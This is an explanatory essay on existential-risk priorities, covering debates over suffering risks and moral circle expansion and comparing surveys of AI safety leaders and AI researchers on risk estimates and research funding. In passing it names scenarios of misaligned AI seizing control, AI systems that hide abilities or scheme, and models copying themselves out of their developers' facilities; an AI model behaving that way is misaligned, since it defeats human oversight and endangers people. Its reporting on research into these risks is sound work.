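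According to 80,000 Hours, so little is known about s-risks that most current work is either research or encouraging others to join the field. Because the field is small, each new researcher is more valuable if there are good projects to work on. But the field may be small partly because good projects are hard to find, and we can't tell whether this is true from the number of people working in it.

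### The case for survival, even if suffering comes first

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing extinction is good under most moral views that judge actions by their consequences, and probably isn't harmful even under strongly suffering-focused ones. DiGiovanni wrote a detailed reply.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which humans extend today's world into space, taking farmed and wild animals with them. Whether that future is good on balance depends on how each creature's welfare is weighted. If welfare counts in proportion to a creature's number of neurons, humans dominate the total and the future is good. If it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, small wild animals dominate and the future is bad.

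People less focused on suffering put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Our descendants' goals might match the ones we would have after careful reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. The exact opposite seems very unlikely, because there are so many other things to want. Powerful people who share our goals would then do a lot of good on purpose, while most of the harm would be a side effect of pursuing other goals. If they devoted even a small share of their resources to creating extremely happy minds, that could outweigh the suffering of all the minds they used as tools.

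DiGiovanni's main objection is that great happiness in one place may not make up for torment in another. If it always could, then a world of perfect happiness would be worse than one with a huge population in agony, provided the second world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Counting suffering 100 times as much doesn't avoid it, because one can add 100 times as many barely happy people. DiGiovanni suggests avoiding it by holding that no amount of happiness can compensate for sufficiently intense suffering. Someone who accepts this can agree with every forecast Brauner and Grosse-Holz make and still consider the future bad. But the view is hard to accept, because it implies that even one case of such suffering would outweigh the happiness of a whole galaxy. DiGiovanni acknowledges that every theory in this area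 conflicts with some very plausible claim.

The reply also includes an argument for people who weigh good and bad equally. Many of them think a good life requires freedom, real relationships, contact with reality and more, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. If a good future depends on many things going right and any one failure can produce a bad future, the average future could be much worse than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose. However, people work hard to get the complicated things they want, and hardly anyone wants to create pain. So the argument should make an optimist less confident, but it doesn't show that the average future is bad.

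Both sides give little weight to the popular argument that humanity should survive because wiser descendants can always decide not to settle space if settling it would be wrong. Descendants wise enough to make that choice would probably create a fairly good future anyway. In the worst futures, cruel or indifferent agents are in charge, and they wouldn't stop settling space. In one calculation by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop later adds only 0.07.

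Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a better argument for pessimists. If humans die out, aliens or another species from Earth may settle space instead, and they would probably share fewer of our values. A person who expects humans to do harm should expect these others to do even more. DiGiovanni answers with the same kind of inequality used for rebuilding after a disaster. If the chance that somebody else settles our part of space is 20%, they would have to be more than five times as bad as humans before human survival reduced the expected suffering. They would also start millions or billions of years later, so they would reach fewer galaxies. There is so little evidence about aliens that this argument can't give either side much support.

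The disagreement matters more in practice for AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views favour a future guided by human values over one guided by a misaligned AI, which gives pessimists an extra reason to work on alignment. DiGiovanni very tentatively suggests that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would, because humans like creating living things. If that is right, the downside-focused case for alignment is much weaker and depends mostly on whether researchers can avoid near misses.

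Another dispute depends on how much more future people will spend on goals we would approve of than on the opposite goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume they will spend 40 times as much, and estimate that the suffering humans prevent by rescuing beings elsewhere in the universe could outweigh the suffering they cause. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is 10 at most, and calculates that this is low enough to reverse the result. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 40 from 10. Kruus argues more generally, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future will be good on average.

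Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that measures against extinction prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate, and that a stable, cooperative world is less likely to rush the development of AI. They roughly estimate that preventing those smaller catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but replies that people who mainly want cooperation should work on it directly.

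The two sides are closer than they may seem. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that even on the most sceptical moral view they can construct, targeted work against extinction is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral", apart from work on misaligned AI, which they think is probably good. DiGiovanni argues that other work is better, but he doesn't argue that anyone should try to make extinction more likely. A downside-focused donor who accepted either argument would probably not give first to pandemic prevention.

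### Moral circle expansion

Some people would rather work on moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to give moral weight to beings they now mostly ignore, such as farmed animals, wild animals and, in future, digital minds. Anthis (2018) argues for making this a priority in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how to expand the moral circle.

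Anthis distinguishes population risks, which could reduce the number of beings in the future, from quality risks, which could make their lives worse. Population risks are a huge problem if the future will be excellent. But even giving suffering and happiness about the same relative weight as most effective altruists do, Anthis expects the far future's value to be close to zero on average. In that case, preventing extinction achieves little, while improving the future could turn some of the worst outcomes into some of the best.

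An aligned AI does what its designers want, so alignment can't help beings the designers don't care about. Anthis imagines a sophisticated program that runs an asteroid mine. The program might be able to suffer, but people may never notice because it has no face and doesn't cry. Powerful creatures have long used weaker ones, and punishment may work better than reward for making digital workers obey.

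Optimists reply that people's moral circles have been growing for centuries and will probably keep growing. Anthis largely agrees, but worries about what happens if the growth stops too early. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. Digital minds are even stranger to us than chickens, so people may be even slower to care about them.

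When Anthis's essay appeared on the EA Forum as *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, a commenter objected that wider moral concern would make the crucial difference in relatively few of the ways an AI dystopia could come about. If alignment fails completely, for instance, it doesn't matter whom the designers cared about. If alignment succeeds and people then think carefully for a long time, they may come to care about digital minds without any campaign. Expanding the moral circle helps most if people get control of powerful AI and lock in its values before they have done that thinking. Estimates of how likely this is depend on forecasts about lock-in, which are also central to the dispute over extinction.

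Anthis thinks the strongest objection is that technical research may be more tractable than changing society's values. The size of the moral circle is also hard to measure, and a campaign for chickens may do nothing to extend moral concern to software. Anthis's answer relies heavily on neglectedness, since very few people are trying to expand the moral circle for the sake of the far future.

Some supporters of this work were animal advocates before they became interested in the far future, so they could be accused of suspicious convergence, or too conveniently concluding that the cause they already favoured is also best for the far future. Anthis discusses this bias in an essay, along with biases that might lead someone to favour alignment research, such as enjoying technical problems. Lewis, who first warned about such convergence, donated $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on the condition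 that Anthis publish the essay, though Lewis didn't necessarily agree with it.

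## What do surveys show about researchers' priorities?

Most of the AI safety leaders who answered a February 2026 survey wanted more work on preventing AI-enabled human takeovers, but they were split over whether work on misaligned AI should get more or fewer resources. Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety, seem to contradict each other. The typical respondent in one saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable, while only 3% of respondents in the other named existential risk as their greatest worry.

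### What safety leaders want more of

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees how large the risk was and where the field should put its resources. They published answers from the 59 people who agreed to have them shared.

The median answer to the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

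Some of this spread may come from the wording of the question. The question covers every cause, not just AI, and one attendee was mostly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which attendees understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but said this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future in which humans deliberately hand over to successors who keep many of their values. So an attendee who answered 60% could be expecting a better future than one who answered 20%.

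The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas. The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures (improving the futures in which humanity survives) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

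On human takeover, 43 of the 59 respondents answered "more" or "much more". The average score for misaligned AI surprised the organisers, but it is very close to zero. If all 59 answered this question, their scores add up to about −8, so the average would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher.

That average also combines opposing views, which differed by when attendees expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, and the median answer was 2033. Attendees who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards fewer.

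People who expect AGI soon may think researchers are running out of time to solve alignment, while those who expect it later may think the field will solve it at its present size. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. On average, people who put AGI one standard deviation earlier gave risk estimates about 6 percentage points higher. That difference is small compared with the range of answers, which ran from 5% to 95%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole split.

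Attendees also chose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with votes from 15% of the 58 respondents.

If everyone had used all three votes, the average sub-field would have received votes from 21% of voters, so technical research did worse than average. But we can't tell from the votes whether someone who didn't choose it considers it the fourth-best use of extra resources or useless. Technical research was also a single item on the list, so we can't tell which kinds attendees value. Other surveys have asked experts to rate individual areas of technical research.

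### Objections to the summit survey

One critic of the published results objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared an outlook common among effective altruists. The critic guessed that this outlook accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Well-known people with this outlook had also written memos for the summit that called for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put these high on the reading list. The critic thought that polling like-minded people who had been given these memos, then presenting the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe, would mostly amplify views that were already prominent.

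An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group and that some talks and popular memos stressed human takeover. But soon after the memos went online, attendees' votes set their order, and attendees voted heavily for those about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

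The votes suggest that attendees weren't just repeating what the organisers had told them to read. But the complaint about invitations still stands, because people chosen for a certain outlook would probably vote for memos that express it.

Another commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't share this outlook: people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and multi-agent side of safety, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's fiercest critics, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that.

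The results may also understate how much people disagree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to become an AI safety leader. People who worry mainly about the harms AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and few would go to a summit on existential security.

A more basic problem is that the question about resources can be read in two ways. Suppose the field spends $100 million a year, half of it on misaligned AI, and an attendee would like it to spend $150 million, with $60 million on misaligned AI. Spending on misaligned AI would rise by $10 million, but its share of the budget would fall from 50% to 40%, so the attendee could reasonably answer "more" or "less". The critic suspected that some people had imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one. If so, the −0.14 averages answers to two different questions.

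### Sixteen forced rankings

In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Will MacAskill described a separate exercise he ran at the same summit. He asked people to imagine placing "a highly capable person who could productively work on any area" and to rank nine areas, using each rank once. Nobody could put every area first, so the exercise avoids the problem of the growing budget.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
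| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't affect each other but can predict each other's choices) |
| 9 | Space governance |

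Only 16 people completed the survey, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the summit.

MacAskill combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an area more points the higher each person ranks it. This method favours areas that everyone ranks fairly high. Suppose first place is worth 9 points and last place 1. Eight people rank misaligned AI first, power concentration second and governance fourth, while the other eight rank governance first, power concentration second and misaligned AI fourth. Power concentration then wins with 128 points to 120 for each of the others, although it is nobody's first choice. MacAskill's result could therefore reflect strong support for work on power concentration from all sixteen people, or a compromise between people with other favourites.

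Misaligned AI came second here, ahead of seven other areas, even though the larger group wanted, on average, to give it slightly fewer resources. These results are compatible because a person might think misaligned AI is the second-best area for a talented newcomer and still think it gets too large a share of resources, especially if they accept MacAskill's estimate that it gets at least ten times as much as preventing concentrations of power.

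### Earlier disagreements among specialists

Two older surveys show that specialists already disagreed about the dangers of AI several years ago, though the summit results could give the impression that they once agreed on a single danger, misaligned AI, and have only recently found others.

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one responsible:

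- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Several AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and humans lose control once the systems are powerful enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans, or make one far worse.
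- Somebody misuses AI on purpose.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for "other scenarios". Most respondents didn't consider the scenarios equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

In the survey, respondents' estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Under complete polarisation, with six equal camps each certain of a different answer, the average would have been about 28 points. The group was therefore between a third and two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation. Few respondents were confident in their own estimates. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as one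 is about the odds of a fair die).

The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%, leaving the other 50% for war, misuse and everything else. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile AI. So researchers had begun to spread their concern more widely well before the talks and memos of 2026.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people in May 2021 and got 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One respondent gave about 2% to both, and another gave 98% and 96%.

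The gap between a respondent's two answers is more informative about their priorities than either number alone. One respondent gave 80% and 70%, and another gave 20% and 90%. Both were very worried about AI systems that don't do what people intend, but the second thought technical research was "necessary but not sufficient" and that avoiding disaster would take far more. They could share a threat model and a sense of alarm and still want to fund different work.

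Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 people in that group (58%) did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, when he first made the prediction. Still, he was a well-connected member of a small field, and he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were about the central problem they worked on.

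### One greatest worry

AI researchers in general are a much larger group than AI safety specialists. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on a survey their team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about three quarters of them from people at universities or research organisations.

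The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for forecasts, and got 3,718 answers. They sorted these by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. The team concludes that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

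The 3.4% for existential risk depends a good deal on how the team divided the categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "power concentration" (3.9%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, so one researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" served as an example of disempowerment, not of existential risk. Together the four categories come to at most 12.3%, which is more than any single worry on the list.

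But that total includes people who don't fear a catastrophe. The team's example of a concern about power concentration is a complaint that a few companies control data and computing power. Other categories can be merged too, such as malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about alignment. Karanam still thinks such fears are a small part of the picture, and no reasonable way of merging the categories would make them a majority.

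Expectations about AI also affected the answers. About half of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), and much less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%). People who don't think a technology is coming have little reason to make it their top worry, whatever their values.

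### How 5% and 3% can both be right

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction usually comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 edition, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% in two versions and 10% in the third.

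Suppose every AI researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with false information. They would all answer 5% if a survey asked for the probability of extinction, but if it asked for their single greatest worry, they might all name misinformation instead. In the earlier American study by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction risk was also 5%, but extinction came sixth when people ranked eight issues.

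The AI Impacts survey also shows this pattern. It asked 1,345 of the researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and economic inequality (71%). So the two surveys agree fairly well on similar questions.

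| Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | How much concern false information deserves | 86% say substantial or extreme |
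| AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3% name existential risk |

Neither kind of question measures priorities directly. A low probability can still justify a lot of work if the outcome is bad enough. A worry can top the list because it is immediate or because the respondent recently read about it, and a respondent's second worry may not appear, however serious it is.

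Grace and colleagues asked about priorities more directly, and 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. They also asked about the problem that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half of respondents called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. As with the summit's vote on technical research, people can consider a problem serious without wanting another researcher to switch to it.

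### Does the question create the fear?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

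The assumption matters because it makes the answer a conditional probability. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance that they would cause an extremely bad outcome if they do, the overall risk is 1%. The survey's question about long-run impact includes this assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are at least as high. A researcher who thought advanced AI was impossible could have answered zero to those three.

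Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to a related suspicion, that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation offered payment and gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before reaching any mention of extinction. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the later questions.

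Grace's best evidence against the charge that activists inflated the result comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. But this partly supports Dietterich's other complaint, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the headline number. Grace answers that those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

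Answers to two versions of the extinction question also suggest that the numbers are rough. The version that asked only about catastrophes that happen because humans can't control AI had a median of 10%, while the broader version, which covered AI advances in general, had a median of 5%. The narrower kind of catastrophe can't be more likely than the broader kind that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size shouldn't differ this way if everyone has a settled estimate.

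Grace also discusses an experiment that could cast more doubt on the survey's estimates of extinction risk. Researchers first gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. If people generally respond this way, a median of 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace replies that only one study has found the effect, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and these answers can't all have been clumsy ways to write a tiny number. That seems right about the larger answers, but it doesn't show which wording better captures what people believe.

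Other critics object to what the survey left out. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace concedes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey didn't recruit from the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers from those conferences might well have ranked the scenarios differently.

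O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. Policymakers have to guess at the risks anyway, because a decision to speed up or slow down a technology rests on an assumption about how dangerous it is.

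Grace criticises the London survey in turn for its low response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. The London team reports 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, while 4% matches the number whose answers the team analysed. With so few replies, the results could be biased in either direction, and the London team expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

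Both surveys are also getting old, because AI has improved a lot since 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports on a newer survey.

### Smaller disasters

Experts' answers also depend on how big a disaster the question describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 on the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

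Superforecasters have been much less worried about extinction than experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3% and specialists in existential risk 4.75%. The comparison is loose because the panels are different and four years apart. But it suggests that superforecasters may expect serious AI accidents or attacks while doubting that any of them would kill everyone.

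People with these forecasts could easily support the California law on catastrophic AI risk, which has a similar threshold for deaths, and still refuse to fund research on extinction. A survey that asked only about "catastrophe" would group them with people who fear human extinction.

### The reasons behind the answers

An attendee at the summit who answered "much more" to human takeover could have any of the three reasons from the earlier example for putting lock-in first: a forecast of how likely it is, a judgment of how bad it would be, or a belief that other work is crowded. The survey can't separate these reasons. It had no question about how bad each outcome would be or how likely a human takeover was, and attendees could disagree about whether life under a dictator counts as "permanent human disempowerment".

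Grace and colleagues have the same difficulty with their 11 scenarios. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a respondent was very concerned about a scenario because it seemed likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

Some attendees gave reasons in their comments. One considered all the areas extremely important and scored them mainly by neglectedness. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian states, because those agencies were more likely to cause that danger. None of these reasons depends on an unusual moral view. But the organisers picked out these few comments as notable, so we can't tell from them how common such reasons were.

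People who expect AGI soon want more work on misaligned AI, which suggests that forecasts affect priorities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these people may also work in different places, read different things and hold different values, any of which could explain their priorities.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about their disagreement. A survey about priorities could ask each person for the three estimates behind their ranking: how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be compared with extinction, and how much of the risk an extra $10 million would remove. The researchers could then replace everyone's probabilities with the group's median and recalculate the rankings. If most people's rankings then matched, differences in their forecasts had caused the disagreement. The researchers could do the same with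 the estimates of what money can achieve, and then with the scores for badness.

If respondents disagreed about how bad an outcome would be, the survey would still need a follow-up question, because one person may rate a dictatorship as worse than another does only because they expect a crueller dictator. The survey would have to describe the same dictatorship to everyone, including its prisons and the freedoms it allows, and then ask again how bad it would be.

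## Which research directions do experts favour, and where do they split?

One survey of technical research does more to separate people's reasons than the summit's survey, because respondents rated importance and tractability separately. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results to help funders choose which areas to support.

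The team divided the field into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. Participants picked the categories they knew and said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
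- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues scored each area by multiplying its two average ratings, for a maximum of 25. These areas scored highest.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities models gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
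| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Participants favoured work that gives early warning. By the team's count, six of the top ten areas are about testing for dangerous abilities. The mathematical theory of deep learning came last.

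### Three or four raters

The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, the area would have dropped from first place to sixth.

If ratings typically have a standard deviation of one point, the average of four ratings has a standard error of half a point, and a score of about 19 has a standard error of about 3 points. First and fifteenth place are only 4.25 points apart, so chance could account for most of the order in between.

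The same people probably also produced several of the top scores. Three of the top five areas belong to one category, tests for specific dangers, and at most four people rated each area. Participants chose a category and then went through its areas, so the raters were probably mostly the same for all three. If they were generous raters, or worked on such tests themselves, they would have raised all three scores. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

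Small groups of raters are more likely to produce very high or very low averages. The three lowest-ranked areas had three raters each, while the five areas with at least 14 raters ranked between 6th and 25th. The best-supported result near the top is probably the sixth-place area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has thought to test for. Sixteen people rated it, and their averages were 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

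O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of their ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of the 29 was work on preventing AI from concentrating power. Its absence shows that hardly anyone rated it, not that it scored low. Most of the participants who described their background specialised in machine learning or computer science, and few worked on policy. A year later, most of the attendees at the summit wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeovers.

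### Agreement on testing, disagreement on cures

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much the raters disagreed. The table gives standard deviations, in points on the five-point scale, calculated as the square roots of the published variances. If half the raters gave 1 and half gave 5, the standard deviation would be about 2. Every area in the table had at least five raters.

| Research area | Raters | SD, importance | SD, tractability |
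|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest agreement** | | | |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 6–7 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| **Strongest disagreement** | | | |
| Building AI systems that people can prove safe | 12 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
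| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 6–7 | 1.72 | 1.47 |
| Data-centre security | 7 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 5 | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| Tamper-proof hardware | 7 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

An average can badly misrepresent what people think. Specialists split into two camps over the importance of provably safe systems, but a funder who read only the average rating of 3.92 would see mild approval. Only two combinations of twelve whole-number ratings give both that average and the published variance. In both, seven or eight people gave the top rating, three or four gave 1 or 2, and nobody was neutral.

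One likely reason for the split is that some researchers fear a clever AI could hide its intentions from every test, in which case only a mathematical guarantee might be good enough. But nobody can yet give one for a large language model. *Expert Survey* doesn't show whether the low ratings for importance came from people who reject this fear or from people who doubt that companies would ever use a provably safe system.

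Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, appears in both halves of the table. Experts agreed that it is worth checking whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed about analysing features and circuits, the parts of a network that seem to represent particular concepts or carry out particular steps. Four or five of the seven raters agreed that this analysis was important and the others disagreed, as the published figures again imply that nobody gave a neutral rating.

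This dispute predates the survey and has continued since. In interviews from 2023 and early 2024, reverse-engineering neural networks was the most popular research direction, with six votes, but two people opposed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list with more than 100 contributors, still describes it as unclear whether such techniques do better than simpler ones.

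Newer evidence may also narrow the split over "limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks". The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. Compared with the standard methods that developers apply after the main training, this made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the dangerous material later. Someone who rated the direction's tractability low in early 2025 might well rate it higher now.

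### Important, but not for $10 million

In eight areas, experts rated importance at least one point higher than tractability. Six of these are about security:

- controlling who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- storing the weights and their encryption keys safely
- checking the hardware and software that suppliers provide
- running models in sealed computing environments
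- stopping a model from copying itself out of the building
- detecting models or training data that somebody has tampered with

The other two are about understanding models, namely how they reason and how to get them to reveal what they know.

Access control had the largest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). Only two areas scored higher for importance, but access control came 44th overall. O'Brien and colleagues think areas with this kind of gap probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and suggest that governments could pay for them.

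Security may be a particularly poor fit for a small grant because a thief needs only one way in. Suppose protecting a company's models from theft costs $200 million, and spending any less leaves a way in. A charity with $10 million would achieve almost nothing on security and would do better to spend the money on something else, while a government with $1 billion could cover the full cost and might reasonably put security first. The two could rank the areas differently even if they shared the same values and forecasts.

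The word "measurable" in the definition also favours some areas over others. Research on testing produces measurements, so its funders can see the results. A theorist might need ten years to produce anything useful and have nothing to show after two. The definition therefore partly explains why theoretical work did badly, though the raters may also simply have thought little of it.

### A hundred deaths or everybody

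The importance question set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths, close to those in the state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Participants who strongly agreed that an area would reduce such harm gave it a 5, whether they thought it would prevent a few terrible accidents or human extinction.

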